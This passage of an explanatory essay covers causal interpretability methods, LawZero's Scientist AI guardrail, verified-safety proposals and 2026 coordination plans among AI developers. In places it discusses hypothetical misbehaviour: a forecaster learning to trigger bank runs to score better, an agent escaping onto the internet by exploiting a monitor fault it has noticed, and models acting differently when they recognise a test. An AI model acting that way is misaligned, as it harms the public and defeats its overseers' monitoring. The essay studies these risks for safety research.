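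2. Run it on a source input, 4 + 7 + 9. It answers 20, and S is 11.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the part of the network that we think holds S with its state from the source run.
4. Compare the answer with the simple model's prediction. With S = 11 and c = 3, it should be 14.

Other answers would suggest that we had the wrong part:

| What the replaced part holds | Answer after the swap |
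|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| Only a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Only b | 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 |
| Only c | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| The sum of a and b | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| The final answer | 20 |

A part that held a and b separately would also give 14, so the test doesn't show that the network has already added them. One swap could also succeed by luck, so researchers test many pairs of inputs and report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the simple model's.

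Networks often spread a quantity over several neurons, which makes it harder to find. Suppose one neuron holds S − c, another holds 2c, and the network adds them to get its answer, S + c. The neurons hold 0 and 6 in the base run, so S = 3 and c = 3. They hold 2 and 18 in the source run, so S = 11 and c = 9. Replacing only S in the base run with its source value should give 11 + 3 = 14. Replacing the first neuron gives 2 + 6 = 8, replacing the second gives 0 + 18 = 18, and replacing both gives 20, so no swap of whole neurons gives 14. But S always equals the first neuron plus half the second, so we can convert the base run's two values into S and c, replace S with 11, and convert back. The neurons then hold 11 − 3 = 8 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the answer is 14.

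Distributed alignment search automates this step by training a conversion, called an alignment map, to make the swaps produce the predicted answers. The map in the example is linear because S is a weighted sum of the neurons' values.

Li and colleagues' experiment on the Othello network is the best-known early experiment with similar logic. In the simple model, the moves so far determine the board, and the board determines which moves are legal, so changing the network's internal board should change the moves it predicts. When the researchers altered the internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. A network that had only memorised which moves tend to follow which would not be expected to respond this way.

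Richens and colleagues point out that work of this kind recovers a representation of the current state, but not a model of how that state will change. They also warn that it is risky to treat a network's response to interventions as proof that it has a world model, because requiring the network to adapt correctly comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This seems less of a problem for the Othello experiment, where the researchers observed the response rather than required it.

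Researchers have also disagreed about the form of the board representation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Li and colleagues found a non-linear representation, but Nanda and colleagues later questioned that interpretation. Whether the representation appears linear can depend on the choice of variables. If a network records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move, a piece's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two gives the colour. The representation would therefore appear non-linear to someone looking for black and white pieces, but linear to someone looking for the mover's and the opponent's pieces.

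### When several explanations pass

Even perfect accuracy may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute xor, the function in the earlier two-coin example. A network could do this in many ways, such as checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or checking for "A but not B" and "B but not A". One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to test every part of it.

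The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then started from two candidate formulas for xor and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. These counts exaggerate how many accounts there are of what the network computes, because they treat the same formula in different neurons as a different explanation. But both formulas had perfect matches, so perfect accuracy isn't enough to determine which one the network uses.

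The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This is mildly encouraging because language models learn many tasks, but nobody can count all the explanations for networks as large as theirs. Méloux and colleagues also examined a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

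Flexible alignment maps make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable (as it is for text), that different inputs always produce different internal states, that every possible answer is reachable from each layer, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. A complex enough map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the base and source inputs and supplies whatever internal state leads to the predicted answer.

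Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In one task, a text mentions Juana and Kristi, then describes Kristi giving something away, and a language model has to name Juana as the recipient. A complex map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. One of the larger models began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but such a map matched it almost perfectly to the algorithm at every stage of training, so the map itself must have done most of the computation.

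One safeguard is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low, as one would expect from a lookup table. Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say this restriction may be advisable if researchers have reason to think the features they are looking for are linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* offers some support, since it reports no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly non-linear representations.

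Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment about grammar. In a version with invented numbers, a language model writes a plural verb when an internal quantity n is above zero, and n is −1 for every singular subject. We add a neuron g that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no connections to later layers, so it can't affect the output. A linear map can describe the same internal state by the two numbers g and n − 2g, which are −1 and 1 for a sentence about one man. If we replace g with +1, its value for a sentence about one woman, keep n − 2g at 1 and convert back, n becomes 1 + 2 = 3. The model then writes "are" instead of "is", as if the subject's gender controlled the verb.

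The paper calls this a parasite feature, in which the map links a direction that only separates the inputs with one that steers the output. It reports finding such features in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high score after swaps is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be correct, even with a simple map.

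### Deciding which features the data can identify

One reply is that a useful explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues objected that distributed alignment search can activate normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues answered that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control what the network does. That is enough for some purposes. For example, someone who only wants a chatbot to be more polite may not care whether there are other ways to achieve it.

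In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) answer that success of this kind may not last when conditions change. Developers who edit a fact in a model may find that the old answer returns when someone rephrases the question. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say exactly what they are trying to measure and which other explanations their evidence can't rule out, but they don't demand a single true explanation.

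In terms of Pearl's three levels, an internal state that predicts when a chatbot will refuse a request shows an association. If changing the state makes the chatbot refuse more often, that shows the effect of an intervention, but it doesn't prove that the state is the only mechanism or that changing it will work against new attempts to get round the refusal. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. They mostly blame unsettled terminology, such as different uses of the word "encodes". *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) finds a similar gap in a 2023 study of GPT-2 Small, which traced a behaviour to particular components without stating whether they covered all the causal pathways.

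Researchers can use causal representation learning to work out in advance what they can hope to find inside a network. They usually look for features, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as structures in a network's internal states that predict a concept and are causally relevant to it. Many use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an internal state as a list of numbers, most of them zero. They hope each number stands for one concept. But different lists can fit the same internal states about equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that the concepts are the right ones.

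Joshi and colleagues recommend training a sparse shift autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, apart from their order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic. Researchers therefore know what to check in their data, but they still have no list of a network's true concepts to compare the results with.

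In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study when trained networks represent the true variables behind their data in linear form. They prove that the best solution does so if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are variables. With fewer dimensions, it generally does not. Large language models probably have to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the theorem does little to justify linear maps for them. But Zhou and Klindt also prove that, under further conditions, researchers can recover the individual variables if only a few are active at a time.

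Researchers may sometimes be able to use blocks of variables instead of individual ones. One network might store an object's position as distances north and east, and another as distances along two diagonals. Changing only the first number would move the object in a different direction in each network, but setting both numbers to represent a given location would mean the same thing in each. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that blocks keep their causal meaning however a network arranges the numbers inside them, as long as researchers keep track of which block stands for which concept. The guarantee no longer holds if a change of representation mixes different blocks. In the paper's small artificial experiment, interventions on blocks transferred between separately trained networks had roughly the intended effects.

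How precisely researchers must identify a feature therefore depends on what they want to do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that identifying a block may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, while editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. Safety checks can be harder still, because they often involve counterfactual questions, such as whether an answer would have been harmful if nobody had intervened. Researchers can run a network again on the same prompt without the intervention, which they can't do with a patient. But to learn what a model would have said had it not recognised that it was being tested, they have to decide which internal states count as that recognition and what else should stay the same.

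## Whether a causal world model makes an AI system safer or more dangerous

If evaluators can't tell how an AI system would behave when it doesn't think it is being tested, developers could build a system that has no goals to hide, or check each action against a model of its effects before allowing it. Both approaches need a causal world model to predict what an answer or action would change. But that model would also be useful to a system with a bad goal.

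### A system that explains but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system without goals, called a Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could suggest hypotheses and experiments to scientists, help researchers build more powerful AI, or act as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another AI's proposed actions. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. He thinks people can get AI's benefits without accepting AI agents, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

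The most attractive part of the argument is its claim that more computing power would make a Scientist AI safer as well as more useful. An agent with a slightly wrong goal can do more damage as it gets better at planning. A Scientist AI's training, by contrast, has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the starting assumptions, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.

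Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in detail:

1. A program labels the training text. An old advertisement that calls smoking harmless becomes a record that the advertiser made this claim. Whether smoking is harmless is a separate, unknown fact.
2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given these records. A helper network proposes facts that might explain each claim, and one of these must always be that the claim is true.
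3. Ordinary code decides whether to release the Predictor's answer.

The hypotheses behind the probabilities are structural causal models written as programs, and shorter programs start out more probable. The design also treats the system's own published answers as interventions. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the system announces a low risk, but a 99% chance if it announces a high one, because depositors will withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be accurate once announced. If developers scored the system on how its published forecasts turned out, it could learn to cause bank runs by announcing 99%, which would score better because a near-certain failure is easier to predict.

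Under LawZero's design, training can reward the Predictor for correctly estimating what each announcement would do, but never for what its announcements actually do. The outer code then chooses between the two forecasts by a written rule, such as preferring the less harmful one.

### How the guardrail measures harm

The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it:

added risk = log-odds(harm | do(release)) − log-odds(harm | do(withhold))

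The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The code withholds an answer if the added risk, measured as the rise in log-odds, reaches a threshold. This makes it stricter about rare disasters than about harms that are already likely. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds rise by about 0.7, from −4.60 to −3.89. It would release an answer that raises the risk from 40% to 50%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41.

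Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds, together they could raise a 1% risk to 60%, even if none of them reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the safety of the whole series as a separate assumption. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be wrong if someone asked how to stop a gas leak.

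### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

A partly trained Predictor might underestimate harm often enough for the guardrail to fail. The 2026 paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the risk of a chosen harm by more than a set amount. Its main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups with similar error on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is an upper bound on how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

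Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why R might be tiny. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, R could be far larger. Networks generalise, so a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, R would be at least about 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that systematic errors of this kind should be rare, and that nothing in training should favour them. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice, and the proof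 assumes that C is finite.

LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The paper reports no experiments on those conditions. It specifies what the labelling program must do but gives no finished method for doing it. The safety argument also covers only harm that an honest system could foresee from the data.

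Building the system could also be expensive, because the design doesn't allow developers to start from an existing language model. LawZero had $30 million at its launch, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio said then that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version large enough to meet that standard.

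### Checking actions against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to verify what an AI system does, whatever its goals. A world model predicts the system's effects on its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to prove that the system meets the specification, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

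Suppose an AI controller proposes to raise a furnace's power by 50 points. In the world model, each point adds 5 degrees, and the furnace loses between 0 and 50 degrees to the room. If it starts at 1,100 degrees, it will end up between 1,300 and 1,350. The specification sets a limit of 1,400, so the verifier can approve the change.

The model has to be causal because the proposal is an intervention. If operators usually raise the power when the furnace is cold, its records could mislead a verifier about the effect of power, just as the invented hospital's records were misleading about its treatment. The proof also depends on the model's accuracy. If a blocked pipe can add 80 degrees and the model leaves this out, the furnace could reach 1,430 degrees despite a valid proof. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out others.

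The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has pursued this approach since 2024 in its Safeguarded AI programme. It originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In late 2025, it stopped a funding round for machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably have chosen no teams, because it now expected that many of the capabilities it wanted would arrive soon anyway.

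The programme's updated plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for that research into tools for writing and checking models and proofs. International agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The programme ends in late 2027.

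This narrower aim has good precedent. Ammann cites a US defence project in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter. Software suits the method because people can define exactly what each instruction does, whereas nobody can define the workings of an epidemic or an economy so exactly. Ammann suggests that for scientific models whose causal structure is uncertain, verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness, and a consistent model can still be wrong. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be little evidence that anyone can verify actions against a causal model of society.

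Other researchers would let AI systems act but make them cautious. These agents would learn the structure of the world and of other minds, including what people want, and choose actions that minimise harm to others. A mathematical sketch of the idea uses Asimov's laws of robotics as its example. Such an agent might avoid many harms that come from misunderstanding people. But its good behaviour would also depend on the rule to minimise harm, because knowing what people want can help an agent deceive them.

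### The same model serves any goal

The con artist illustrates a general argument against expecting causal knowledge to make AI safe:

1. An accurate causal model lets a system plan for any goal that depends on the variables in the model.
2. Better planning increases the harm that a system with a wrong goal can do.
3. A broadly useful causal model also covers people and institutions.

It follows that causal competence adds danger unless the system has the right goal.

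The invented hospital, whose raw records make a helpful treatment look harmful, shows how this works. The table gives the results if a system must treat everyone or no one:

| | Goal: most recoveries | Goal: fewest recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| System uses the raw records | Treats nobody: 55% recover | Treats everyone: 65% recover |
| System uses the causal model | Treats everyone: 65% recover | Treats nobody: 55% recover |

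Whether causal knowledge makes a medical AI system safer depends on the system's goal. Knowing what a treatment does helps a system with the right goal save patients, but a system with the wrong goal will cause more deaths than if it were mistaken about the treatment.

Richens and Everitt prove that an approximate causal model is enough to compute good policies for any utility over the same variables, which supports the claim about planning for any goal. But computing those policies may be very hard, since there are 10^20 possible 20-step plans when each step has ten options. In the *ACED* tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most causal questions correctly but repaired almost none of the failing systems, so current models can have much of the relevant knowledge without being able to use it well.

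How much the harm grows depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the goal is right, G the benefit of causal knowledge if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Causal knowledge helps on average when

p > L / (G + L)

In the hospital example, G and L are both ten points, so p only has to exceed 50%. If a wrong goal could do 100 times as much harm as the right one does good, p would have to exceed 99%. A system also needs some way to act. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare an AI system without this ability to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot affect the world.

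Not every useful model has to cover people and institutions. The furnace controller needs to know about heat, not about how to persuade its operators. But if the safety specification forbids manipulating the operators, the world model has to cover what would manipulate them. So a broad safety guarantee requires some of the knowledge that would make a badly directed system dangerous. A Scientist AI would have this knowledge too, since its designers want it to predict how people and other agents plan and deceive.

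Bengio accepts much of this argument. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says that intelligence can serve very bad goals, held by either people or the AI. Because this risk grows as systems become more intelligent, he proposes building a system that has no goals.

### Does a predictor stay a predictor?

A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that lists possible actions, uses the AI to predict which is most likely to achieve the user's goal, carries out that action, feeds the result back to the AI and repeats. The whole system would then have a goal, even if its Predictor remained perfectly honest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that users could build such agents and called for technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent it.

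LawZero does not object to all such systems. In the 2026 paper's design, any goals are written in code that people can inspect, and the guardrail checks proposed actions. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network's weights. But people can't tell from code that maximises profit which plans it will lead to, and someone with a copy of the whole system could remove the guardrail. The paper's safety argument doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. In an interview reported in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio says that even a safe method could be misused, and that it also needs strong governance.

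Developers could also undo the design by accident. Training the Predictor on the results of the agent's actions would probably improve the agent, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove, which is the pressure to influence the world. The design may prevent an AI system from developing its own goals, but it offers much less protection against the goals people give it.

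### Acting before the effects are known

All these plans also need an accurate causal model, and observation alone often can't provide one. A person or an AI system then has to experiment, which means acting before the effects are known. A guardrail can't fully solve this problem, because it needs the causal model to check whether an experiment is safe, and the experiment may be the only way to learn that part of the model.

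Even small risks matter if there are many experiments. If each of 100 independent experiments had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one causing serious harm would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An AI system could experiment in a simulator or start with actions that people can reverse, but a simulator may lack the effects that nobody has discovered yet. A Scientist AI could design experiments and leave people to decide whether to run them. This adds a check, but those people still wouldn't know what will happen.

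A system may also infer causes where there are none. People often do this, for example when they attribute an election result to one speech, and language models learn from what people write. The mistake is dangerous if it makes a useless safeguard look effective.

Suppose a factory has an accident in 20% of weeks. It installs a safeguard, and five weeks pass without an accident. If the safeguard does nothing, the chance of this is 0.8^5, or 33%. If it halves the accident rate, the chance is 0.9^5, or 59%. A system that keeps only the best explanation would conclude that the safeguard works. A Bayesian system keeps both explanations and updates their probabilities. If it started with 50% for each, it would now give the safeguard a 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.33) = 64% chance of working, which is too low to justify removing other protections.

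This reply is convincing in principle, but two problems remain. First, more data will not always identify the right causal model, because some models, such as the earlier chain and fork, fit all observations equally well. The Bayesian system at least remains uncertain between them, which is safer than picking one. Second, checking every possible model takes too much computation. Five variables allow 29,281 causal diagrams without loops, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18, which would take about 130 years to check at a billion per second. A model of the world needs far more than ten variables.

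Bengio and colleagues agree that exact calculation is usually impossible. Their Predictor approximates the probabilities and can average over a few explanations from the helper network, so it could miss the explanation that matters most. If a dangerous hypothesis had a 1% probability and the system drew 20 explanations at random in proportion to their probabilities, it would miss the dangerous one 82% of the time. The helper network should do better than random drawing because it learns to propose relevant explanations, but nobody knows how much better in a system of realistic size.

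### What evidence would separate the views

The main claims on both sides have very different support:

| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Training that ignores the effects of answers prevents hidden goals | Mathematical argument; untested at scale |
| Dangerous Predictors are extremely rare | Informal argument about coordinated errors; untested at scale |
| A verifier can keep an AI system's actions safe | Verified software has withstood attacks; untested at scale for effects on society |
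| Causal knowledge helps a system pursue any goal | Proof for idealised agents; untested at scale |
| Keeping several causal hypotheses prevents overconfidence | Sound in small examples; approximations untested at scale |

To test LawZero's main claim, researchers could train two equally accurate systems on the same data, one with LawZero's objective and one with ordinary rewards. They could then ask both for forecasts that affect the outcome, as in the bank example. If LawZero's system also steered events towards particular outcomes, this would count heavily against the design. As a cheaper first step, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model with their objective and comparing its safety and accuracy.

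They also propose to train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. Even 1,000 safe Predictors would show only that the dangerous share is probably below 0.3%.

Testing the argument about goals would require a different experiment. Researchers could give simulated agents the same wrong goal but causal models of varying accuracy, then measure the harm with and without a guardrail. If harm rose with accuracy even when the guardrail's model was as accurate as the agent's, better causal models would not be enough to keep agents safe. If the guardrail kept harm low as both models improved, Bengio's proposal would look much stronger, at least for systems whose developers keep the guardrail on.

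## How causal systems would affect coordination among developers

A guardrail protects people only if every developer of a dangerous system keeps it in place, and a developer that spends time on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies and governments therefore discuss coordination, meaning common limits that each company accepts because the others do. Hardly anyone has written directly about how causal systems would affect coordination. The published work on computing power, verification and competition is about AI in general, so applying it to causal systems requires inference.

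### If training took less compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Regulators find it useful because a developer can estimate it in advance, and because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Unless the developer can rebut the presumption, it has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

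Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour:

| Training compute | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 10,000 | $14 million |
| 10^24 operations | 1,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10^23 operations | 100 | $140,000 |

If a causal system could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using a hundred times less compute, a university department could afford to train one, and the presumption would not apply. A model that would normally take 5 × 10^26 operations would still exceed the threshold after a tenfold saving, but not after a hundredfold one. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but only if it knows about them.

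Compute thresholds weaken over time even without a causal breakthrough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about two and a half years and a hundredfold saving about five. A causal breakthrough would create the same problem but give regulators much less time to adjust.

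Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability. If costs fall tenfold, a capability that used to cost $100 million costs $10 million. The performance effect is that the same spending achieves more, so a company that spends $1 billion gets what would have cost $10 billion. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead and probably encounter dangerous capabilities first. An agreement among a few leading developers could still allow time to prepare defences, even if it couldn't stop the capabilities from spreading.

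This conclusion assumes that everyone can use the more efficient method. A small company that discovered such a method and kept it secret might reach the frontier without belonging to any agreement. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when extra performance stops being useful, as Pilz and colleagues say happened with programs that read handwritten digits. This limit probably applies to a causal model of a single machine but not to one of society.

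Byrnes describes an extreme case in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects human-level AI to come from a new, brain-like learning method, and guesses that training it would take roughly one gaming graphics card. Once people had developed the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it. An agreement among five large companies would then have little effect, and he thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are would help governments only marginally.

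Byrnes is not writing about causal systems, and he bases his guess on his views about what the brain computes. His point about politics applies more easily to causal systems. He says that researchers who want to replace language models often present their work as safer, using words such as "robustness", "controllability" and "interpretability". Advocates of causal systems make similar claims, so a campaign against large language models could direct support towards methods that regulators would find harder to monitor.

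The main counterargument is that no causal system has shown such savings in computation at the level of the most capable models. kausable's founders told Tech.eu that their approach could dramatically reduce the computation AI requires, but this is a hope for future systems. Do-PFN trained for two days on one graphics card, which is less than 2 × 10^20 operations even at 10^15 per second, but its task is narrow.

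Compute requirements might also fall gradually. Early versions of a new method are often inefficient, so a company with a large data centre could get results before anyone could run the method on a single graphics card. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that any new paradigm needed for human-level AI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. Do-PFN, a nearly ordinary transformer, fits this expectation. If developers add simulated causal systems to general training, causal competence will come from the same large training runs that regulators already watch. LawZero's design, which has to start from scratch, could need more compute than usual.

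### Letting rivals inspect the world model

Elon Musk has suggested that developers give rivals access to their models before release to look for security risks, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Rivals could find some failures this way in any kind of system, but they would not learn why the developer believes there are no others.

An explicit causal model might give them more to work with. Suppose a company claims that its agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping onto the internet this year. Its model multiplies the probabilities that the agent tries, that a monitor misses the attempt, and that the network's defences then fail:

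0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

A rival that has tested similar monitors might reply that they miss 40% of attempts, which would raise the result to 0.4%. The two companies could settle this by testing the monitor. The rival might also point out a missing arrow. If the agent tries to escape mainly when it has noticed a fault in the monitor, the monitor will miss more of its attempts than an ordinary test suggests. If a network output only "0.1%", the rival would have no specific step to dispute.

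People can write such an argument about any AI system, though, because it describes the company's safeguards and not the agent's world model. Disclosing the world model would help only if the agent used it to choose its actions, and rivals couldn't assume that it did.

Sharing looks more useful for a guardrail that checks actions against a separate world model, because that model affects what the system is allowed to do. If several companies used the same model, a correction by any of them would benefit them all, but an unnoticed error would weaken all their guardrails at once.

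Companies may not want to share their simulators or causal models. The chief executive of kausable told Tech.eu that training on simulated causal systems gives his company more control over what its models can understand, which he considers "a very defensible" commercial advantage. A company with this view is unlikely to give its simulator to competitors. Publication can also be dangerous, since a detailed model of what would bring down a power grid helps attackers as well as operators. Pilz and colleagues warn that a company can't take back a model's parameters once it has released them, and the same would be true of a published causal model.

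An outside evaluator could instead inspect the model in confidence and tell rivals whether the safety claims are correct. The evaluator could also put rivals' questions to the model and pass on the answers. But enough answers about interventions would let rivals reconstruct the model, much as Richens and Everitt's procedure reconstructs a model from an agent's choices, so the evaluator would have to limit the questions. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US speed up development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other. It is still a conjecture that explicit causal models would make such verification easier.

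### Competition for experiments

Developers of causal systems have a reason to collect experimental data, because passive records are often not enough to establish cause and effect. Many companies can copy the same public text from the internet, but a company that wants the information from a rival's private experiment has to repeat the work.

Companies with many users have an advantage in running experiments. The earlier pricing test needed about 29,000 visitors for each of two prices. A company with 100 million daily users could run about 1,700 such tests a day on separate groups, while a company with 100,000 could run only one. Experiments in laboratories and with robots have different limits. Buying more chips doesn't make a cell culture grow faster, and a robot can test only one way of picking up a cup at a time. kausable has made robotics a priority partly because training data are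 hard to collect there.

Competition for experiments could make coordination easier in some ways. Laboratories and robot fleets are fairly easy to find, so governments could regulate access to them if compute thresholds stopped working. If only a few companies could afford such facilities, fewer parties would have to agree.

A company can run experiments through a product that people are using, and the resulting improvements attract more users. If the company delayed a release, it would lose data as well as sales, so it would have more to lose from a pause than a company that relies on public text. It might also be tempted to try risky actions on its users before it understood the effects.

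The Financial Times piece on causal world models proposes emerging markets as test beds and co-developers, because their problems provide useful experimental data. Countries that host experiments might gain more say over causal systems than they have over systems that depend mainly on chips. Companies could also use such arrangements to move risky experiments to the countries with the weakest rules.

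How much private experiments matter would depend on how good simulators become, since anyone with a simulator's code can generate more artificial training data. They would matter most where simulators are poor, as they probably are for much of biology and human behaviour.

### The coordination proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 people signed, including Google's Danny Sawyer. He thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. The letter doesn't specify any tools,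 so its request applies equally to causal systems.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. As quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

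Embedded evaluators could examine a causal system as well as a language model. They might also notice a new method that needs little compute, which someone monitoring data centres from outside would miss. But they can work only inside companies that admit them, and a plan for frontier companies would probably leave out a company with nine employees, such as kausable.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar gap. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures apply to signatories' systems regardless of how they learn, but not to the systems of developers that haven't signed.

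On 30 November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it includes mandatory risk assessments, independent tests that could lead a government to block a model, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

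Legislators would have to decide which models count as powerful. The summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) describes Amodei's June proposal for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. An efficient causal system could fall below the threshold and escape such a law. A law based on capabilities would avoid this problem, and so would the industry body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed, if it tested every capable model before release. Representative Greg Casar, who thinks Amodei's plan is too weak, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, which would also require a way to measure capability. The choice of test could matter a great deal for causal systems, since models ranked in nearly opposite orders on *ACED*'s causal questions and its repair tasks.

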